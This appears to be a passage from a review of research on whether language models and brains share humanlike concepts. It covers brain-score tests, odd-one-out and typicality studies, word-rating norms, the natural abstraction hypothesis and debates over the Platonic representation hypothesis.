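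Models trained on different languages can also arrange their representations in similar ways. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared three BERT models, trained separately on English, Chinese and French. A rotation fitted on some sentences also lined up the models' representations of other sentences across languages, relative to a baseline of untrained models. But the three models had the same design, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a brain would arrange its representations in the same way.

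### When high-scoring models fail stricter tests

Some of the strictest tests so far come from research on vision. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings of ten people watching more than 1,000 three-second videos. Several very different models matched the recordings nearly equally well. One had learned to fill in missing parts of videos, another to match pictures with captions, and a third to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions.

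To separate them, the researchers compared activity in each brain region with activity in all the others. The first visual area, V1, detects simple features such as edges. Activity in one person's V1 most closely resembles activity in another person's V1, followed by the nearby areas V2 and V3, and then areas that recognize objects. Every visual region has a similarity profile like this, and the profiles were very similar from person to person. If part of a model works like V1, it should have the same profile. A model that resembles V1 and the object areas equally well isn't a good model of V1, though it may still be useful for predicting brain activity.

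Every model's profile was further from the human one than people's profiles were from each other. The models with the highest overall scores, from the V-JEPA family, did badly on this test in most regions. These results come mainly from distances rather than regression, so using a distance-based measure doesn't remove the problem.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the usual method would find the right model if it were among the candidates. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictured objects was the odd one out, using a regression to reweight and mix each model's features. They then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgements with as much random variation as people show. They fitted all 20 models from scratch to each set of artificial judgements and checked which one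 predicted it best.

The model that had generated the judgements should have fitted them best every time. With thousands of judgements, it did so less than 20% of the time, and even with 4.2 million, less than 80% of the time. Picking a model at random would have been right 5% of the time. The errors were systematic, with one model in particular repeatedly fitting best when others had produced the data. Refitting caused much of the problem because it moved the models' arrangements towards the human one, which made the models harder to tell apart. When the researchers allowed less refitting, they could identify the right model more reliably, but all the models predicted human judgements less well.

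The reason for the failures in Avitan and Golan's study also applies to comparisons between language models and brain recordings. An encoding model reweights a model's features too, so it can hide differences between models. But their figure of 80% doesn't apply to these comparisons. They tested choices, not brain activity, and they say that one can't infer from their results how serious the problem is for neural data. A brain recording is noisier than a choice between three pictures, but it also contains much more information. The problem is worse in neuroscience in one respect, because the true model, the brain itself, is never among the candidates.

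The test of regional profiles may be less informative for language. Visual areas range roughly from simple to complex, so each has a distinctive profile, but language areas are more alike. Lepori and colleagues found that features chosen to predict a voxel in one language region predicted voxels in the other language regions almost as well as they predicted voxels in the same region (0.50 against 0.51). The profiles would therefore be nearly flat within the language network, and the test would need to include other parts of the brain. Jia applied a similar test to language models and none passed, but his processing may have lost most of the signal.

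In *Modeling the language cortex with form-independent and enriched representations of sentence meaning* (2025), researchers replaced sentences with pictures of what they described and ran the pictures through vision models. With enough pictures per sentence, these models sometimes predicted activity in the brain's language network better than some language models did. This adds to the evidence that very different systems can provide the information needed for a good brain score.

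### Training models to match the brain badly

Most of these studies only compare existing models with the brain. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) instead changed how well models matched the brain and looked at what else changed. They used BERT, a small GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion weights, and trained them further on text that people had read in a scanner, either *Harry Potter* or stories from *The Moth*.

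This training aimed to keep the models good at predicting words while making their representations useless for predicting the readers' brain activity. A small added network predicted the brain images from the representations, and the training adjusted the language model's weights to make those predictions worse. Control models went through the same procedure with the brain images in scrambled order, which left no real link between text and brain activity for the training to remove.

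Merlin and Toneva then tested both kinds of model on more than 200 data sets about grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Overall, the control models did significantly better than the low-match models. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama but not for GPT-2, where the results on one set of stories were inconsistent because the training had removed less of the match. When the results were averaged over all the models and texts, the difference was not significant in any single area, such as grammar or meaning.

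Models trained to match the brain more closely did better than the control models in every setting, but they didn't always beat the original models, which had received no extra training.

The researchers conclude that a language model needs to match the brain in order to be competent at language. Their results make it hard to dismiss the match as an artefact, because removing an artefact shouldn't harm a model's grasp of grammar. But they don't show that the brain is special. Models with high brain scores also tend to be good at predicting Antonello and Huth's translation system, so a model trained to be useless for predicting that system might lose just as much competence. Merlin and Toneva's scrambled images don't rule this out, because they contain no information about the text.

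Their tests of competence also measure what information a model's representations contain, not whether the model uses it. For each data set, the researchers train a small classifier to read the answer, such as whether a word is a noun, out of the representations. The language model itself only predicts words. On parts of the text left out of training, the low-match models did this about as well as the control models, which the researchers had made a condition of the comparison. Classifiers could therefore read less information from the low-match models, with no clear effect on the models' predictions. Either the models hadn't been using much of that information to predict these words, or they still had it in a form that neither the classifiers nor the encoding models could read.

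## Does next-word training produce human concepts when they are tested directly?

Researchers can also compare models' judgements with people's without using brain data, and they now give models the tests psychologists have long used to study how people group things. Models sort things into roughly the same broad categories as people and give similar ratings of how pleasant or concrete a word is. They match people less well on finer distinctions and on how things look, feel and involve the body.

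### How the tests work

In an odd-one-out test, like the one Avitan and Golan used with vision models, people pick which of three objects is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which describes a large collection of these choices, explains why the third object matters. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, because both are food, but they might pair the milk with wine if wine replaces the table. Many such choices reveal which properties people use to compare things, even if they couldn't list those properties.

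Researchers can also ask people to rate how similar two things are on a numerical scale, but one person may answer 5 where another who sees the same similarity answers 7. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that odd-one-out choices don't require people to use a scale in the same way, or to know exactly how similar two things seem to them.

Typicality tests measure how good an example of its category something is. Robins and penguins are both birds, but people consider a robin the better example. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch made such ratings famous in the 1970s with her theory that people organize categories around their best examples. Other researchers have asked thousands of people to rate words on dimensions such as how pleasant they are or how much people experience the things they refer to through smell, and published the average ratings as "norms".

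### Choosing the odd one out

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave models the same 4.7 million odd-one-out questions that 12,340 people had answered about 1,854 objects. The people saw photographs, and Gemini Pro Vision, a Google model that accepts images, also received pictures, while GPT-3.5 received a written definition of each object.

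The researchers then described each object with 66 numbers, fitted separately for people and for each model. The similarity s of two objects is what you get by multiplying their numbers position by position and adding up the products. For objects A, B and C,

P(C is the odd one out) = e^s(A,B) / (e^s(A,B) + e^s(A,C) + e^s(B,C))

In an invented example with two numbers per object, one for vehicles and one for redness, a fire engine is (1.5, 1), a yellow bus (1.5, 0) and a tomato (0, 1). The similarity is 2.25 for fire engine and bus, 1 for fire engine and tomato, and 0 for bus and tomato. Under the formula, the tomato is the odd one out 72% of the time and the bus 21% of the time. Without the number for redness, the bus would be the odd one out only 9% of the time. Because of differences like this, fitting the numbers to people's choices can reveal that people are using color, even if nobody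 specified color in advance.

Of GPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, 31 had a correlation above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. This is a lenient threshold, since a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to only 16% shared variance. Animals, food, electronics and transport appeared in all three sets. People had dimensions for red, white and black, which both models lacked. The models instead had some narrower categories, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock.

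Some of the difference in color may come from the test itself, because a photograph of a tomato shows its color but a definition may not mention it. Du and colleagues report that a language model's choices are closer to people's when it is given descriptions of the particular image.

They also report that the 66 numbers predict GPT-3.5's own choices with 87% of the best possible accuracy, but this doesn't measure how humanlike those choices are. A more direct comparison with people used every possible triplet of 48 objects. The similarities implied by the choices of Llama 3.1, a small language model, correlated at 0.51 with those implied by people's choices. For Qwen2-VL, a similarly small model that saw the images, the correlation was 0.70.

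More recent models don't clearly do better. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, tested 77 open models on 128 of the same objects. Later versions of the paper add GPT-5.4. They asked each open model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They arranged the objects in a space based on the model's answers and fitted this arrangement to the human one with Procrustes analysis, the method Li and colleagues used on brain responses. The score is the share of variance in the human arrangement that the fitted one explains.

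Several open models scored higher than GPT-5.4, although they do much worse on general tests of ability. Among the open models, those that did better on general tests tended to match people better. But the older fastText word vectors also did well, which suggests that much of the match on everyday objects needs only information about which words occur near each other.

The scores may understate how similar the models are to people, because the models compared words while the people compared photographs. The researchers checked that words and photographs produce similar arrangements, but the two tasks still differ.

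### Broad categories and typical members

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized typicality ratings from three classic studies of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They compared these ratings with representations from more than 40 models of up to 72 billion weights.

The researchers had an algorithm sort each model's representations by similarity into as many groups as there were human categories. They measured how well the groups matched the human categories with a score that is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical groups. The score averaged about 0.55 across models, using each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, reached 0.60, and the old word vectors Word2Vec and GloVe scored close to modern models.

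The models' representations, however, reflected typicality only weakly. If a model's representations reflected typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The researchers measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name and correlated the result with people's ratings. For most models, the correlation was below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, and most of the models that predict the next word were below 0.15. Correlations were even lower in the layers that best separated the categories.

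But the researchers never asked the models which bird is more typical. Their main typicality scores come from the bottom layer of the network, which represents each word without its context. A word may be close to "bird" there for reasons unrelated to typicality, for example because writers often explain that a penguin is a bird but rarely need to say so about a robin. The weak correlations therefore show that typicality isn't easy to read from distances between words, but they don't show that the models lack information about which birds are typical.

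Some models do much better when researchers ask them related questions. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studied generalizations about categories, such as "birds fly". The researchers asked models how likely a member of a category is to have a certain feature, and how likely something with that feature is to belong to the category. Across individual models, the correlation with people's answers ranged from 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and from 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. These questions draw on similar knowledge to a typicality test, since a typical bird has the features that most birds have, but they don't measure typicality itself.

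The results for events are less favorable. *Hey, guess what* (2026) asked people and models which events are typical in a given situation, and found that the models mostly disagreed with people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, only one of 28 combinations of model and prompt, GPT-5.4 reasoning step by step, scored above 0.4 both on events meant to be typical (0.43) and on events meant to be atypical (0.51). The items may account for some of the disagreement, since people rated the supposedly typical event as more likely in only 80% of the newly generated cases.

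Shani and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that models compress information aggressively while people keep richer and less efficient categories. They base this on a score that adds the information needed to specify a grouping to the average spread within its groups. The models' groups scored better than human categories, but the method partly guarantees this result, because the algorithm that made the models' groups minimizes spread, and people weren't trying to do that when they formed the human categories.

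People's concepts also differ, so a model has no single human concept to match. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, most of whom assumed that others meant the same thing. Typicality ratings average over these differences, so a model could match the ratings closely and still miss much of the variety. Xie and Alanwar report that no model yet has the conceptual diversity of a human population.

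### Feelings, senses and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Six concerned the senses, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. The other seven weren't tied to particular senses or movements, and included valence (how good or bad something is), arousal (how exciting it is) and imageability (how easy it is to picture).

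The table gives the correlations between people's average ratings and those of the two OpenAI models on five of these dimensions. Some figures come from the study's preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
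| Experience through the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The researchers also tested whether each model resembled individual people less than people resemble each other. In 16 of the 28 comparisons outside the senses and movement (four models on seven dimensions), they found no evidence that the model was less similar. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those were for GPT-4.

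A model can match one person's ratings more closely than another person does, as GPT-4 did for valence. Averaging can make such a match easier, since each person's ratings contain personal quirks, while a model's may be closer to the average of many people's. A closer match doesn't make the model's concept of a pleasant thing more human than a person's.

The ratings also may not measure the models' own concepts. When the researchers used the original instructions for the sensory questions, the models answered that they have no body and can't experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each word. A model still uses its internal representations to answer, as the researchers argue, but a system with quite different concepts could also give the right answers if it knew enough about people. For example, a zoologist can rate how strongly a dog would experience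 various objects through smell without having a dog's concepts.

Tests that don't specify the dimensions give models less help. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) asked 21 models to list properties of abstract concepts, a task psychologists had already given to people. People tend to mention bodily feelings, emotions and social situations. No model's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern above 0.37, while groups of people correlated with each other above 0.9. The models came closer to people when asked for ratings instead. The study also found internal features related to bodily and social experience in Google's Gemma models, so these models seem to contain some of the right information but don't use it as people do when describing a concept freely.

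Color shows the same difference between having information and using it. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how GPT-4's similarity ratings for colors and consonants reproduce patterns found in human ratings. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* illustrates the idea of learning about perception from text with a hypothetical example, in which explorers try to work out how a planet's extinct inhabitants perceived the world, using only the text they left behind. Text evidently contains a good deal of information about perception, yet GPT-3.5 made little use of color when it compared objects in the odd-one-out test.

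A mind can have a gap in its knowledge of color and still be humanlike. According to Xie and Alanwar, people born blind learn what animals look like from language, and their knowledge agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions but differs on color.

### What text, images and later training contribute

Most of these tests used finished chatbots, so they can't show what next-token training does by itself. Two studies looked at models before the later stages of training. In one, Shani and colleagues followed OLMo-7B, an open model, through its training on text. Its overlap with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps. This is strong evidence that next-token training produces broad categories without any human ratings of answers.

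Studdiford and colleagues compared versions of four open models saved at different stages of training. After next-token training, the models explained an average of 27% of the variance in the human arrangement of objects. The average rose to 33% after training on example answers and 37% after training on preferences between answers. Three of the models then received reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Two improved further, but the third fell from 36% to 24%.

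Across all 77 models, instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a match with people. It might change a model's concepts, or it might only train the model to answer the question. Before instruction tuning, a model may continue "Which item is most similar?" as if it were the start of a quiz page, and name an item almost at random. The same concepts would then score lower before tuning than after it. The brain studies found no similar benefit from instruction tuning, which makes the second explanation more plausible, although they measured something different.

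The evidence on whether training on images helps is conflicting. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on dimensions related to sight. How strongly a dimension related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variance in the improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. They suggest that training on images is responsible, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performs about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that more or better training on text can produce much of the same gain.

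Studdiford and colleagues found no benefit from image training when models compared words, and a small disadvantage after accounting for other differences between models. They tested few image-trained models, so the disadvantage may not be real. In the odd-one-out study, Gemini matched people on more dimensions than GPT-3.5 did, but it was given pictures during the test. A picture of an object may help a model judge the object as people do without changing what the model associates with the object's name.

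Researchers can also train a model to match human judgements. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* trained a vision model on human odd-one-out choices. The model then correctly predicted 61.7% of the choices set aside for testing, close to the maximum of about 66.7% possible given how often people disagree. A developer could probably make a language model's similarity judgements more humanlike in this way, but those judgements would no longer be evidence about what next-token training produces.

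### Could the models have read the answers?

The word norms that Xu and colleagues used are public, and so is much of the research based on them. A model might have memorized the average pleasantness rating for "funeral" from its training data.

The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with other norms, mainly to check that the ratings were valid. GPT-3.5's correlation for valence fell only from 0.90 to 0.83, but Gemini's for arousal fell from 0.66 to 0.15, and PaLM's for valence from 0.78 to 0.44. The other norms are also public and widely used, so even a stable correlation doesn't rule out that a model memorized the ratings.

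A better reply is that the models did badly on many of the published ratings. If GPT-3.5 had memorized the sensory norms, its correlation for sight would have been far above 0.27. This doesn't rule out memorization for valence, because the sensory and movement ratings come from the Lancaster norms and the others, including valence, come from the Glasgow norms. A model that had memorized only the Glasgow norms would show the same gap between feelings and senses. But such a model should have high correlations on every Glasgow dimension, and GPT-3.5 reached only 0.26 for imageability, which is one of them.

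Memorization is a less likely explanation for the category results. Shani and colleagues say that the ratings from the 1970s weren't available in machine-readable form until they digitized them. Recalling a table of ratings also wouldn't be enough to make a model's representations fall into the right groups. The odd-one-out data consist of millions of separate choices, which would be hard to memorize. But textbooks discuss robins and penguins at length, so a correct answer to the question about those birds would prove very little.

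*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) offers another reply by comparing how people and models complete analogies, such as "puppy is to dog as kitten is to …". On a scale where 1 means two sets of answers have the same average meaning, two random halves of the human sample scored 0.90 against each other, and the closest model scored 0.83 against people. The researchers conclude from this difference that the models probably weren't just copying their training data. The difference counts against verbatim copying, but a model could have learned from similar examples and still given different answers from people's.

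The cleanest test would use new ratings, collected after a model's training ended and kept offline until the model had answered. Even then, a good score would not show whether the model had absorbed people's concepts from their other writing.

### From objects to moral concepts

Language models match people most closely on broad categories of objects and on how good, bad or concrete a word is, and least closely on actions with parts of the body and on the properties people mention when they describe abstract concepts. Among objects, Studdiford and colleagues found a closer match for furniture and containers than for animals and food, and for typical members of a category than for unusual ones. Newer models have narrowed the gap in word ratings, but results on objects and events from GPT-5.4, which is no longer among the most capable models, show no general convergence with people.

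These studies provide little evidence about the concepts that matter most for AI safety. Studdiford and colleagues repeated their test with 213 emotion words, and the same kinds of model tended to match people best. The study by Xu and colleagues included a social dimension, how strongly people associate a word with male or female behavior. On this dimension, only GPT-4 resembled individual people as closely as they resemble each other.

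The data also include moral words but don't test moral judgement. For example, Xu and colleagues had people and models rate "justice" on the same dimensions as "flower". Two people can agree that justice is good, abstract and hard to picture, and still disagree about whether a particular punishment is just. An odd-one-out test could get closer to this disagreement by having people and models compare three acts, such as a broken promise, a theft and a lie told to spare someone's feelings, and choose the one that differs most from the others. A model that grouped such acts as people do would share more of the concept than one that only rated the word "justice" correctly, though it might still not act on that concept. Du and colleagues mention earlier psychological research on morality in language models, but their own test covers only objects.

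## Does the world push different learners towards the same concepts?

Even if brains and language models don't share a goal, they could arrive at the same concepts because both learn about the same world. Dogs resemble each other more than they resemble trees, and a learner that ignored this would make poor predictions. This could explain why language models sort everyday objects into roughly the same broad categories as people. If so, an AI system could have humanlike concepts without resembling a brain in its design or training.

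Three theories develop this idea. They differ on how much of the convergence comes from the world and how much from similarities between the learners, which affects whether the convergence would last. Researchers have tested one of them, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in some detail, and found that networks trained separately on images and on text group things in roughly similar ways. There is much weaker evidence that these networks are converging on one detailed representation of the world.

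### Information that matters at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, as he uses the word, is a summary that leaves out most of the information about a thing but keeps what anyone would need to predict its effects elsewhere. The hypothesis combines three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much shorter than a full description contains all the information that is relevant far away.
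- Human compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

The standard example is a gas. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, and a full description would give the position and velocity of each. But every collision magnifies small errors in that description, so almost immediately these details are useless for predicting anything outside the container. Collisions don't change the total energy, however. Together with the volume and the number of molecules, it determines the temperature and pressure. Anyone who wants to know whether the container will burst or burn their hand needs only those few numbers.

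"Far away" can also mean later in time or further along a chain of causes. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but not its individual hairs. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth discusses information at a distance as part of a larger plan to understand what makes something an agent.

The convergence claim is about what happens inside a learner, so two systems that made identical predictions with very different internal structures would be evidence against it. Wentworth accepts that such a pair could exist, as dxu argued about the Solomonoff inductor. The claim doesn't require all learners to have the same concepts at the same time. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but Wentworth expects them to recognize it as a distinct kind of thing as soon as they see some.

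### Natural latents and a biased coin

Wentworth later made the idea more precise with the concept of a natural latent. A latent is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. It is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Given the latent, the parts of the system are independent, so knowing one part doesn't help to predict another.
2. It is possible to recover the latent from any large enough subset of the parts.

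Suppose somebody flips a coin 1,000 times, and its bias (its chance of landing heads) is 0.7. A learner who considers every possible bias equally likely starts by giving heads a chance of 1/2. After seeing one head, the learner raises this to 2/3, because the head is evidence that the coin favors heads. So the learner can use some flips to predict others. But a learner who knows the bias gives the next flip a 0.7 chance of heads whatever came before, so the bias meets the first condition. It also meets the second, at least approximately, because the share of heads in any 500 of the flips will usually be within 0.04 of the bias. The learner could therefore lose half the record and still estimate the bias closely.

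Other summaries fail one of the conditions. The complete record of all 1,000 flips leaves nothing to predict, but nobody could reconstruct it from half the flips. "The coin favors heads" is easy to recover from half the flips, but it omits how strongly the coin favors heads. A learner who knows only this puts the chance of heads at 0.75, then raises it to 0.78 after seeing one head, so one flip still helps predict the others.

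Different learners should find the bias even if they summarize the flips differently. Suppose another learner uses some other summary, M, that also makes the flips independent. If we divide a very long record into two halves, each half is enough to work out the bias, so the two results always match. But given M, the halves are independent, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. The bias must therefore be fixed given M, which means that M contains the bias, perhaps along with other information. So any learner that fully explains the flips has to represent the bias in some way.

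This is a strong result that holds even if the learners don't resemble each other, as long as they make the same predictions about the same flips.

### Gaps in the theory

In 2023, three alignment researchers published a detailed critique of Wentworth's work, after checking with him that they had understood it. One of their objections is that the definitions depend on how somebody divides a system into parts. Suppose 1,000 thermometers measure the temperature of a room, each with its own random error. The temperature is a natural latent because any few hundred readings are enough to recover it. But a statistician could rewrite the same data as the average reading plus each thermometer's difference from the average. The temperature would then no longer meet the second condition, because only the average contains information about it and nobody could recover it from the differences.

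Wentworth replied that physics favours one way of dividing a system into parts. Things mostly affect what is near them, he argued, so a description that mixes readings from different places is unnatural. One of the critics answered that physicists often describe a group of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which also mixes places. This seems a good answer, and the theory still has no agreed rule for choosing the parts.

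The critics also pointed out that the theorems concerned infinitely large systems. Nobody can recover a coin's bias exactly from a finite number of flips, such as 1,000. Wentworth agreed, and later conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

He also agreed that the theory didn't cover how a mind encodes an abstraction. One learner could store the coin's bias as a probability and another as betting odds, or in a form that no simple regression could decode. The argument about M therefore guarantees only that two learners have the same information. They could still arrange or use it differently, so they may have less in common than people who share a concept do.

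Some obvious abstractions don't fit the definition well. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three things, but no single one of them carries information about the number three.

The critics also worried that, years after the work began, nobody had run any major experiments. It is hard to say which result would refute the hypothesis, because "a wide variety of learners" leaves room for exceptions. The evidence from existing networks is mixed. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, developed some of the concepts human players use. But separate training runs of BERT produced networks that generalize differently, even though they had the same design and training text.

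### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a similar claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, but they started from experiments on neural networks. They argue that networks trained on different data and with different goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the networks are supposedly learning to represent the real things that cast them.

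Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect different networks to represent the world in similar ways. First, every additional task rules out some of the ways a network could do this. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs can do so in many ways, but it has fewer options if it also has to count the animals, describe them and predict where they will run. Second, larger networks can represent more solutions, so they are more likely to reach the best one, if there is one. Third, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size, which would stop large networks from using their spare capacity in idiosyncratic ways.

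They also prove that certain networks converge in an idealized world. These networks learn to tell pairs of events that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The best solution makes the similarity of two events a and b equal, apart from a constant, to

log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

For example, suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1 of every 100 short periods, and occur together in 1 of every 200. If they were unrelated, they would occur together in only 1 of every 10,000. The ratio of the actual rate to the chance rate is 50, and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If every event produced exactly one image and exactly one word, these ratios would be the same in the images as in the words, so a network trained only on the images would learn the same similarities as one trained only on the words.

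Real images and words don't correspond in this way. Huh and colleagues admit that language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech." They suggest that networks will converge only as far as their data contain the same information. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks have similar representations but rejects the Platonic reading of that similarity. It argues that the proposed model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection affects the philosophical claim more than the prediction of convergence, since networks could still come to encode the same statistics.

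To measure convergence, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, such as one of a lighthouse, they listed the ten other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly. They then listed the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to the lighthouse's caption. The score is the fraction of pictures in the first list whose captions are in the second, averaged over all 1,024 pictures. A score of 1 would mean that the two lists always matched.

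The highest score was about 0.16, so the two networks shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. By chance they would have shared about a tenth of a neighbour. Scores were higher for better language models and for longer, more detailed captions. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

They found a closer resemblance for colors. Arranging colors by how often they occur together gave roughly the same layout for text and photographs, and both layouts resembled human perception.

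Some of the convergence may come from the people who build AI. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and that the available hardware favors certain designs. Networks could therefore become more alike and more like people, even if other kinds of intelligence would work just as well.

### Adding the brain

Huh and colleagues mention the brain only briefly, as another system that has to find structure in sights and sounds. López-Cardona and colleagues made the brain central to their 2025 review. In their version of the theory, images, text and brain activity are three projections of one underlying reality. They reason that if scale and training push models towards an ideal representation, and if brains share that representation, larger, more competent and longer-trained models should match the brain better.

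The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Across many models, brain match rises with performance, but it stops rising early in training and beyond a certain model size. Even if the match kept rising, that wouldn't settle the matter, because Antonello and Huth, whom Huh and colleagues cite in support, attribute it to generally useful features, an explanation that doesn't require a single ideal representation.

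If we treat brain activity as a projection of reality, a match between a language model and the brain is also weaker evidence that the model has concepts. A photograph and its caption are both projections of the same scene, and a regression could predict some features of one from the other, but neither has concepts.

### Correcting the scores for model size

A similarity score can increase with a network's size even if the networks being compared don't represent things more similarly. Larger networks usually represent each item with more numbers. When there are many numbers and few items, some measures give high scores even to unrelated networks. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so a larger network has more chances to get a high score by luck.

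Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects. They shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, then searched for the best pair of layers again. Many repetitions gave them a threshold that unrelated networks rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. An observed score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

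Gröger and colleagues tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of their measures, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all the items at once. After the correction, the correlation between CKA scores and the language models' performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For scores based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. These correlations measure how steadily the scores rise with performance, not how similar the networks are. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

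Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can remove a real trend. Suppose that in a large model the best pair of layers has a CKA score of 0.45 and would get 0.10 by chance, while another pair scores 0.35 and would get 0.30 by chance. The correction compares the highest observed score, 0.45, with the highest chance score, 0.30, even though they come from different pairs, and gives 0.21. Using only the best pair's scores would give 0.39. The correction can therefore lower a larger model's score more because of a pair of layers that didn't produce that score.

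For four families of language models, the table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA score, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway up the models or at the top, the trend in CKA kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. Two of the families had only three models each, and the trends depended on how the researchers scaled the representations before comparing them. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, a different scaling changed the trend for shared neighbours from 0.84 to −0.92. Even the better-supported result is therefore less secure than Gröger and colleagues' work suggests.

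*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the contrast between local and global measures mixes up two questions. Neighbour lists record only which items are related, while CKA also depends on how closely they are related. To separate the two, the researchers used a global measure that ignores how close the related items are. They joined all the items in each network into a single tree with the shortest possible total length of links, then counted the links that two networks shared.

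More capable models generally shared more links, even after the correction. But when You and colleagues also required the links' lengths to agree, the similarity fell and the trend flattened. The same happened with neighbour lists. They think networks converge much more on relations than on distances, at both scales. However, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to what the neighbour lists already showed.

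This limits what the results imply about concepts. A robin's nearest neighbour could be a sparrow in two systems, while a bat is almost as close in one and very far away in the other. The two systems would then generalise differently from robins to bats.

### Finer distinctions and newer models

With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, two networks may pick the same neighbour because there is no closer match. If the collection contains only a few cars, both networks will list them as neighbours of any other car. In a collection of millions, a vision network can pick a car photographed from the same angle while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are reasonable.

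*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection to 15 million items. The score for images and text, based on each item's ten nearest neighbours, fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. When the comparison used the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score for images and text stayed about the same as the collection grew. The image and text networks therefore group items similarly at a coarse level but differ in which items they place closest together.

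Shi and colleagues argue that the change of scale causes at least part of the fall, because comparing ten neighbours out of millions is a much finer test than comparing ten out of a thousand. This is correct but a weak objection, since Koepke and colleagues wanted a finer test. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, scores for images and text also fell faster than scores for pairs of vision networks.

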